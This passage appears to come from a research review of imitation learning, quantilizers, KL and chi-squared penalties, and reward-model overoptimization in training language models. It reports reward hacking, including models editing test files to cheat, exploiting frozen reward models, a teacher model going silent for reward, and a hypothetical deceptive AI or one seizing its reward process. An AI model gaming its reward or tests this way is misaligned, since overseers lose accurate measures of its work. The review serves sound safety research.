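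The demonstrations kept some influence after the first stage. One part of the training objective still trained the agent to value the human's action above the alternatives, but only in situations the recordings covered. In some runs, the team also added automatic comparisons in which a human clip always beat one of the agent's early clips, which made the reward model work partly as a discriminator.

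About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and the agents played Pong and Enduro better than the humans they had learned from. In two games that require a lot of exploration, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress because an agent exploring at random rarely does anything worth preferring. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

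Ibarz and colleagues also froze some finished reward models and trained new agents on them. In three games the agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. When comparisons continued throughout training, the annotator could mark down a loophole once the agent started to use it, and the team found no lasting exploitation. Eva's continued learning should protect the meeting-halfway game in the same way.

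This design's weakness is that it pulls the agent towards human behavior only where there are recordings. Elsewhere, only the reward model determines how far the agent departs from human behavior. Carey criticized methods that simply add an imitation bonus to the reward, including the one Ibarz and colleagues had built on, and noted that nobody had designed such methods for a reward with errors.

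The quantilizer does limit such departures, but Carey's test of it was small. He and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper demonstrations in about four hours, and the networks that learned from them had two layers of 20 units. In pinball, a smaller q produced no clear rise even in the game score, which the quantilizers were selecting for, although it raised the explicit reward in the other two tasks, as it should. The pinball quantilizers apparently never learned what set the best games apart. This helps to explain their disappointing results, but it also means that the experiment provides little evidence of how a working quantilizer would have done.

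### A reward model with a KL penalty

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, applied both ideas to every output. They started from a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model trained to predict text from the web. This model, which they called ρ, gives a probability ρ(y|x) to any text y that might follow a prompt x. They trained it to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

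1. The model writes four answers to a prompt, and a person picks the best.
2. A reward model r learns to predict these choices. The predicted chance that the person picks answer b is exp(r(x, y_b)) divided by the sum of exp(r(x, y_i)) over the four answers. The team rescaled r so that ρ's own answers had an average reward of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. A copy of the language model, π, trains by reinforcement learning to maximize the reward minus a penalty.
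4. In some runs, people go on comparing new answers while π trains, and the team periodically retrains the reward model on them.

The quantity that π maximizes in step 3 is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Averaged over the answers that π gives, this is E[r] − β KL(π‖ρ). It is Taylor's 2016 objective with α = 1, with the reward model as the score, ρ as the base distribution and β in place of her γ. The best policy is therefore the same too:

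π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

An answer does well under this rule if people would rate it highly and a model of human text would be fairly likely to produce it. The rating is also closer to Christiano's original idea of approval than the human feedback in the 2017 work was, because a person judges the text itself before it has any effects.

GPT-2 models what is likely to come next in web text, including careless and offensive text, whereas Taylor had in mind a model of human actions. Ziegler and colleagues also had more modest aims than Taylor. They used the penalty to keep the answers varied and within the range where the reward model was reliable. In the style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked people to judge only its style. Without the penalty, the model produced strings of repeated words.

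The limit was fairly loose. For the cheerful continuations, the team adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at about 10 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence would have a q of e⁻¹⁰, so it would keep only the best 1 in 22,000 of the answers GPT-2 might give. Spread over the 24 tokens (words or parts of words) in each continuation, that divergence makes each token about 1.5 times as likely as before. These small changes add up to a large change in the whole text, as they did over the quantilizer's ten decisions.

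For summaries, the team fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. If GPT-2 is equally likely to write two summaries and one has a reward 1 point higher, the best policy would favor that one by a factor of about 22,000 for news and 300 trillion for Reddit. Real training stops well before reaching that policy. In a test where the team could estimate the best possible reward for a given divergence from GPT-2, their trained models fell significantly short of it. Limited training, rather than the penalty, may therefore be part of the reason the models stayed close to GPT-2.

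The model trained on 5,000 comparisons did well on the style tasks. Raters preferred its continuations to GPT-2's 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent of the time for description.

After 60,000 comparisons, the summarization models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The share of copied sentences was 71 percent for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news, but they slightly preferred the output of a program that just copied the first three sentences to the models' summaries. Copying makes it easy to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only statements the source supported. Models that also trained on human-written summaries copied much less, but only 11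 of their Reddit summaries and 20 of their news summaries passed the same check.

Christiano had worried in 2016 that raters would fail to notice copying. Here it was easy to notice, and some raters may have rewarded it because a copied sentence is quick to check. The KL penalty didn't prevent this, since GPT-2 already copied some of the time and training only had to make copying more frequent.

An accident showed that the penalty does little to ensure good behavior. A coding error made the model optimize for low ratings instead of high ones, while the penalty still kept its text natural. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. They were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. A model of web text therefore doesn't meet the condition for a quantilizer's guarantee, which is that the base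 distribution be safe.

### Whether the penalty came from quantilizers

The formulas match, but there is no record that one came from the other. Ziegler and colleagues credited the KL constraint to work by Natasha Jaques and others on generating music and dialogue, and cited nothing by Taylor.

Christiano saw the connection. In a 2019 comment, he discussed two ways to stop a learner from exploiting flaws in its overseer. One was "something like quantilizing where you are constrained to be near the original policy", and he explained that his team used a KL constraint to stop the policy from drifting too far from an attempted imitation. The other was something like meeting halfway. He thought both were "tricky but maybe helpful".

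He was more concerned that designers would have to fix the overseer's flaws anyway. Searching through many actions for the one with the highest rating works well, and he expected that competitive systems would need to do it when in use, regardless of any restraint during training. The penalty might slow overoptimization, in which a system pushes a score so high that true quality falls, but the flaws would remain, and a later search could find them.

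### Why text models did without a discriminator

Adversarial training suits images better than text. An image generator can learn from tiny adjustments to its pixels because the discriminator's output changes smoothly with them. Words can't be adjusted slightly, and choosing one at random breaks the calculation that would carry corrections back to the generator. The generator then has to learn by reinforcement learning, which is noisier.

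Language models also made a simpler tool available, the KL penalty, which is computed from the probabilities that two models give to a text and requires no extra network. Ziegler and colleagues already had trouble retraining their reward model during a run, because a bug in any part could ruin the whole run and they often noticed bad labels too late. They recommended collecting comparisons in batches and freezing the reward model between them, whereas a discriminator has to be retrained continually as the learner changes.

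Discriminators didn't disappear completely. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) finds that self-play fine-tuning, a 2024 method that repeatedly trains a language model on expert answers and its own answers, amounts to adversarial imitation.

### The return of the discriminator

By 2025, reinforcement learning had become a standard way to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. There is no such program for essays or poems, but there are plenty of good examples, which made discriminators attractive again.

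*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it compares that answer with an expert's and tries to identify the expert's, or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for choosing correctly, and the policy earns one when the critic chooses its answer instead. Each gets a partial reward for a tie.

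Their first version, in which the critic saw one answer at a time, was unstable. As the policy improved, the critic ended up guessing because it had nothing to compare each answer with. Comparing two answers side by side, as Eva does in the final version of Christiano's game, worked better. The critic also trained on the policy's earlier answers, as Christiano had recommended for Eva. Without them, the smallest model's accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 41.3 to 35.4 percent.

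| Task and model size | Copying expert answers | Training against the critic | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Math problems, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems judged better than the expert's, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

The critic receives only the answers, so this training pushes the answers, but not the reasoning behind them, to resemble an expert's. The expert answers are also fixed, as in Ho and Ermon's work. No person watches the critic and looks for a way of doing the task that the model could copy.

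A discriminator is of little use unless it keeps learning. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5's chat answers. When the discriminator was frozen, the small model began to exploit it after about 300 training steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were nothing like GPT-5's. The model stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator trained alongside it. The largest of the small models scored 52.1 on the main test, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5.

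Other recent work addresses problems Christiano foresaw in 2015. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) holds back the judge's training when the judge risks getting too strong too quickly, to keep the two players evenly matched. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps a student model's older answers for the discriminator to train on. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a discriminator's tendency to learn the expert's style instead of the quality of the reasoning. It counts some of the model's own reasoning as good if that reasoning reaches the expert's answer, and it creates bad examples by adding deliberate errors to expert reasoning.

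### Rewarding success and likeness together

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplied two scores, so an output that failed a check earned nothing, and one that passed earned the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it came from the human demonstrations. On a bug-fixing task where the check was a set of software tests, this raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent and kept the edits about as small as a programmer's. A model trained only on the tests tended to rewrite the whole program, while one trained only on the discriminator made small edits but was no more accurate than before training.

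Their story-writing task came closer to combining imitation with approval, because the model's story passed the check if an AI judge preferred it to a human's. The share of stories that a second, stronger judge preferred rose from 2 to 22 percent. Training on the judge alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of human ones.

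The most striking result came from arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by editing the test file. With a KL penalty, the model cheated more than 96 percent of the time at every penalty strength the researchers tried. With the discriminator, it cheated 1 percent of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent. Another AI model produced the demonstrations and cheated in a tenth of them. Even an ideal discriminator would stop penalizing cheating once the trained model cheated no more often than that, so the 1 percent rate is lower than the theory guarantees.

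Damani and colleagues said the penalty failed because it works token by token, so a cheating answer made of familiar tokens is penalized only slightly. Taylor's formula suggests a simpler reason, that the penalty was too weak. Passing the test was worth 1 point, and the strongest penalty had a β of 0.01. Even if the reference model cheated only once in 1,000 attempts, the penalty for cheating every time would be 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07 points. The experiment didn't test whether a strong penalty would work.

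When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down as the model and discriminator adapted to each other. The researchers got better results by giving it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead. But this requires designers to decide beforehand which kinds of likeness matter, a decision Christiano's game was supposed to leave to the human.

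*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) made that choice explicit. Its discriminator takes only eight numbers as input for each answer, including the answer's length and an AI evaluator's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A person can read the discriminator's weights, as Christiano had suggested for Eva. The expert answers came from GPT-5.1. A model trained to copy them beat the original model in 79.0 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. Further training to maximize the two ratings reduced this to 73.8 percent, while training to match the experts on all eight numbers raised it to 85.8 percent. The discriminator also uses the squares of these numbers, so it can learn that the best rating or length is somewhere in the middle and stop rewarding the model for exceeding it.

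## 2020–2025: Whether staying close to human text prevents exploitation of a flawed rating

Ziegler and colleagues hoped that a KL penalty would keep a language model's outputs in the range where its reward model is reliable. This is hard to test because researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly during training, and human ratings are too expensive for that.

### How quality falls while the score rises

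Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human raters by using a model in their place. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized a language model for the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

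The language model was a version of GPT-3 that had first learned to imitate human-written answers. Gao and colleagues optimized it in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

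- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors overtake them, and each method has its own values for both. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them for longer. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

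Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty, then added penalties of various strengths to see what changed. The penalty raised the proxy score that the model could reach at a given KL divergence, but the gold score at that divergence was no better. In effect, the penalty stopped training early. The model followed the same curve and came to rest sooner, which is useful only if the developer knows roughly where the peak is. Outside an experiment like this one, nobody can see the gold score. (They warned that the result could be sensitive to training settings.)

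The experiment treats the gold score as correct by definition, so it also leaves out the errors of human raters, who may prefer an answer that only appears to be good. The models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues expected that the curves might not hold for models that could.

New ratings should help more than a penalty. If developers split training into k rounds and collect new ratings for each, the fitted curve predicts that the final gold score will be higher by βd ln k. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, but it is consistent with Ibarz and colleagues' finding that continued comparisons prevented lasting exploitation in Atari games.

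Damani and colleagues had tried only weak KL penalties on their cheating model, which left open whether a strong one would work. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a coding task in which a model trained without a penalty cheated 49.8 percent of the time. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating but also blocked most of the useful learning, leaving accuracy within 3 points of its level before training.

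### How much divergence the ratings can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better gold scores, but they couldn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N answers is about σ√(2 ln N) above average. A policy with a KL budget of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers, so its gain is at most σ√(2K). But M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, so the gain can't exceed that of the best of those answers. Once K passes roughly ln M, a larger budget adds no true reward and risks overoptimization.

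This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve safety by collecting more ratings. Ten times as many comparisons support only 2.3 more nats of divergence. Aouad and colleagues tested a range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, it would rise by about 40 percent over that range.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. Growth with the square root of M explained only 80.3 percent, which rules out anything like it. As in the earlier study, no humans rated anything, and the researchers selected and reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

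### Quantilizing a language model

Best-of-n sampling is similar to a quantilizer. It can return an answer only if that answer appears among the n samples, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the language model, which is the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. It also uses a KL budget efficiently. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward possible at each KL divergence and finds that best-of-n comes close to it throughout.

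The best-of-n curves are therefore probably the closest thing to a large test of quantilizing over human-like text. Quality fell even though the cap held, because at n = 1,000 the average hidden cost can rise a thousandfold without breaking the guarantee. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the "hacking threshold" and offers an algorithm for finding it, so that developers can stop there.

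Adam Jermyn raised a more basic doubt in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. He imagined building a quantilizer by asking a language model to describe how a good person would carry out some task, sampling 1/q descriptions and keeping the best. With one sample, the system is about as safe as a random good person and no more capable, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry problems.

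Drawing more samples makes the method both more powerful and more dangerous. The model may describe the work of a biologist more capable than any now alive, whose inventions carry larger risks. As the answers get less likely, the chance also grows that the model is no longer imitating a person. Jermyn's worst case was a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. Stronger selection also requires far more samples, about 1,000 for 10 bits of selection and about a million for 20 bits. He thought developers would do better to train a larger model for longer.

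A commenter replied that Jermyn was making the wrong comparison, because quantilizers were meant to be safer than a maximizer, not safer than the model they sample from. They were intended for tasks where the base distribution is safe and a little selection is enough. This is a fair account of what Taylor had proved, and in giving it the commenter conceded Jermyn's point about hard tasks. The commenter expected most of the danger to come from unsafe training data, with the trade-off between power and safety mattering less. To reduce computation, developers could train a second model on the selected answers instead of drawing a million samples each time.

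Another commenter thought the guarantee fails unless every action's hidden harm has an upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that any useful limit exists. Taylor's theorem requires only that the average harm over the base distribution be low, but nobody knows that average for a model of internet text.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treated the proxy reward as true value plus an error. It found that how far a KL penalty can be trusted also depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly very large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

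They proved that if the base model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Such a policy copies the base model nearly all the time and very occasionally produces an answer with an enormous score. To gain at least 10 points on average, it can produce answers that score above t with probability 10/t. The table compares the KL divergence this requires when the base model's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is e⁻ᵗ, which isn't.

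| Score of the exploit | How often the policy uses it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a more extreme exploit requires less departure from the base model. If the high scores are due to errors, the policy's true value barely changes, because nearly all its answers are still the base model's. A milder form of this problem occurred in the inspection program, where raising the exploit's score from 10 to 100 overwhelmed the KL penalty.

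Quantilizers don't avoid this problem entirely. Kwa and colleagues also considered a system that, like a quantilizer, picks at random from the base model's answers rated above some threshold. If the rating's errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the chosen answers returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because almost all the top ratings come from large errors.

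When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit. Errors that merely average zero at every level of quality don't guarantee this. If only mediocre answers can have large errors, for instance, selecting for very high scores will mostly find mediocre answers.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, using 30,000 strings of random tokens in one test and 16,000 texts from a chatbot in another. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. A search for strings with unusually high rewards didn't change this conclusion. A policy that used the best string found 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only a few hundredths of a point in reward.

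Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, even though light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause this. The most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, and that answers which exploit a reward model also tend to be bad. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of training on human ratings.

Developers can rule out the worst case by capping the reward. This works when very high scores are meaningless anyway, but it works poorly for a stock-trading agent, which would then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

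### A model of a human is not a human

The base model in all these studies stands in for people whose behavior the developers trust. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argued that staying close to the base model may not keep a system close to those people. Two of the team, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, also wrote the 2025 defense of pure imitation, but their concern here is reinforcement learning that starts from an imitator.

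Suppose a human inspector never invents findings. A sample of 1,000 honest reports doesn't prove this, so a model trained on them might reasonably give invention a probability of 1 in 1,000. It is still an excellent model, and the inspector's KL divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. If reinforcement learning then produces a system that invents findings in every report, that system's divergence from the inspector is infinite, but its divergence from the model is only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

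Training an imitator makes KL(human‖model) small, and the penalty makes KL(system‖model) small. Neither limits KL(system‖human), which is the quantity that matters for safety.

More data would reduce the model's uncertainty about inspectors, but Cohen and colleagues argued that some uncertainty always remains in new situations. They analyzed an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that might be generating the human's actions. It gives more weight to shorter programs and updates the weights as it observes the human. The argument then has four steps:

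1. For every program that describes how the human behaves, there is another that behaves identically until some event E happens and then pursues maximum reward.
2. Until E happens for the first time, the two programs make the same predictions. No amount of data can favor one over the other.
3. If the second program is longer by Δ bits, the predictor must give it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
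4. When E happens, a reinforcement learner can start acting as the second program describes, at a total KL cost of no more than about Δ bits.

The extra length covers descriptions of E and the reward, plus the code for a search. It doesn't depend on how long the system acts this way. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the total would be about 693 nats. Over a million decisions, that is less than 0.001 nats each, so a limit that looks strict for each decision could permit this behavior. Only a tight limit on the total over the system's lifetime would rule it out.

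Further training helps because it leaves fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, but the improvement is extremely slow. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compared this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

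The argument matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is bad for people, for example because a system's surest way to get reward is to seize control of the process that awards it. Because the argument concerns an idealized predictor that nobody could build, the team looked for signs of the same behavior in a real language model.

In their experiment, a system based on the open language model Mixtral played a teacher talking to a student, and unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The teacher's reward was higher when another program scored the student's replies as more positive in tone. The team found an ordinary KL penalty hard to tune, so they built the teacher to keep its total divergence from Mixtral below 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

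The teacher learned to say nothing, which made the student more likely to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, for half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral also assigned a high probability to continued silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. When allowed 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the unmodified model's teaching above the 10-nat teacher's 85 percent of the time and above the 20-nat teacher's 89 percent of the time.

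Ten nats corresponds to a rarity of roughly one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. The system had therefore probably moved much further from human behavior than from the model. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, even though the average divergence per token was lower. They recommended that developers track the total divergence instead of the average.

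The experiment was small, its reward was crude, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. It also didn't test every part of the argument. In the theory, the predictor gives weight to a reward-maximizing policy because the policy is simple to describe as reward-maximizing, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment does show that a system can take a one-time penalty to tip a language model into a pattern that people would rarely follow, then continue that pattern with little further penalty.

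Cohen and colleagues proposed replacing the imitator with a more cautious one. It keeps every explanation of the human's behavior that remains reasonably probable, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations gives it. Suppose two explanations remain for how a driver would react to an obstacle:

| Action | First explanation | Second explanation | Cautious imitator |
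|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Swerve | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Accelerate | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The cautious imitator changes the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Its probabilities for actions add up to 70 percent, and it uses the remaining 30 percent to ask a human for help. As long as the true explanation is among those it keeps, it never gives an action a higher probability than the human would. A system's KL divergence from the cautious imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so limiting the first also limits the second, and the system cannot take an action the human would never take.

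Such an imitator might correctly handle Yudkowsky's tenth barrel, where an ordinary predictor confidently says "red". If it still thought the person might say something else, it would ask. It would ask less often over time, since the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. But the exact method cannot be computed, and nobody has trained a modern language model to approximate it. A group of separately trained models could replace the list of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues hesitated to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might omit the explanation that matters.

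### Stricter penalties

Other researchers kept the ordinary base model and changed the penalty. The most popular replacement is the chi-squared divergence, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define as

χ²(P‖Q) = ½ Σ Q(x) (P(x)/Q(x) − 1)²

The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio P(x)/Q(x), while the KL divergence grows only with the ratio's logarithm. It is also closely related to the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016. Limiting the chi-squared divergence is equivalent to limiting the Rényi divergence with α = 2, which lies between the KL penalty (α = 1) and the quantilizer (α = ∞).

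With rewards from 0 to R and a weight of β, the chi-squared penalty lets an answer become at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as before, while the KL penalty allows up to exp(R/β) times. When R is ten times β, the limit is about 11 times under chi-squared and 22,000 times under KL. For the inspection program with a weight of 1, the chi-squared penalty would reduce the share of invented findings from 98.6 percent to 9.8 percent. But the limit rises with the range of scores, and an exploit scoring 100 would bring the share back to 98 percent.

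Huang and colleagues applied the idea to direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They changed one line of the algorithm to add the chi-squared penalty to the existing KL penalty. They proved that, under some assumptions, including bounded rewards, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. They also constructed a case in which the KL penalty alone cannot give comparable results, because at every weight the policy either overoptimizes or is much too cautious.

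In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) did the same for selection among samples. They proved that best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows, and designed a chi-squared version whose guarantee doesn't weaken with more samples. The table shows how both methods changed one small model's accuracy on school math problems, using up to 8,192 samples and four reward models.

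| Size of reward model | Best-of-n | Chi-squared version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The new method helped most with the worst reward model and made no clear difference with the better ones. Its reported results also use the best penalty weight, which a developer might not know. In other tests, many differences weren't statistically significant.

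### Limiting where a system goes

A penalty on each action can miss harm that builds up gradually, a weakness that quantilizers share. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated program that gives insulin to diabetes patients and whose reward overemphasizes saving money. The program gives slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions stay close to the normal policy while the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

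Their remedy is to limit how far the system departs from the base policy in the situations it reaches, as well as in what it does there. They assume that the proxy reward has a correlation of r with the true reward under the base policy. Measured in standard deviations, the improvement in true reward is then at least

(1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Here χ² compares how often the two policies reach each combination of situation and action, and Laidlaw and colleagues define it without the factor of ½. If the correlation r is 0.6, the proxy improves by 1.9 and χ² is 4, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. But the proxy can't improve by more than √χ², so at this correlation it has to achieve over 80 percent of that maximum before the formula guarantees any improvement in the true reward.

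Nobody can calculate this divergence directly in a complicated environment, so the team trained a discriminator to tell the system's situations and actions from the base policy's. A tool from the imitation work thus became part of a penalty. They compared several penalties in simulations, where they could measure the true reward (higher is better):

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on situations and actions | χ² on situations and actions |
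|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |

Each penalty prevented the disasters in the second column of results. For insulin, nearly all the further improvement came from taking situations into account, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. In a test with chatbot answers, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 without a penalty. Limiting situations makes no difference in that test, because a chatbot that answers once doesn't affect what happens next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected it to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. All these figures are for the best penalty strength, and finding it required the true reward.

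*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework, but other recent work relies less on staying close to a base model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the score of any answer about which the reward model is uncertain, then picks the best of n as usual. An unusual answer can still be chosen if the reward model's uncertainty about it is low. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward solutions where small changes to the model have little effect on its reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This method did better than a KL penalty in training on human preferences and also stopped a model from tricking an AI judge on math problems.

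## 2023–2026: Whether a model can learn from a demonstrator it cannot match

A penalty for straying from a model of human text works only as well as that model imitates people. Imitation is hard for a learner that can't match its demonstrator, like the slow block-stacking robot in *Against mimicry*. Christiano proposed that the demonstrator work in a way the machine can follow. Language-model researchers have since faced the same problem, usually with a larger model as the demonstrator, and some of their solutions resemble his.

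### Copying the manner without the knowledge

After ChatGPT appeared, developers tried to reproduce it cheaply by training weaker open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this worked, using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The models were trained on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote which, and rated about 70 percent of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

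Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, moved the other way. ChatGPT itself scored 31 percent.

| Size of imitator | Before training | After copying general conversations | After copying 6,000 answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 20% | 15% | 27% |

The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13 percent of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did 81 percent of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same question again, it used a list 83 percent of the time. Asked how two learning algorithms differ, one imitator followed ChatGPT's structure of an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

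Gudibande and colleagues suggested that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess. This is a milder version of the robot's problem, since the learner copies whatever parts of the demonstration it can. The result is also relevant to Christiano's guess that machines might be able to fool people before they can do the work. The models picked up a convincing tone by copying ChatGPT's style, though nobody trained them to persuade, and raters without expertise missed their errors. They copied ChatGPT's caution just as easily and became less toxic.

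### Easier lessons for smaller models

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning instead of facts in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They trained ten models on worked solutions to 7,500 math problems. They compared short solutions with long ones that included second thoughts and corrections. Separately, they compared solutions from a small teacher with solutions from a large one. The table gives the Qwen models' average scores on five math tests.

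| Learner's size (parameters) | Short solutions | Long solutions | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

The smallest models learned more from the simpler material, while models with about 7 billion parameters or more learned more from the harder material. Llama models followed a similar pattern. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, higher than with either kind alone. A small model specializing in math did better with long solutions than a general model of the same size, so the limit seems to depend on a model's prior knowledge as well as its size.

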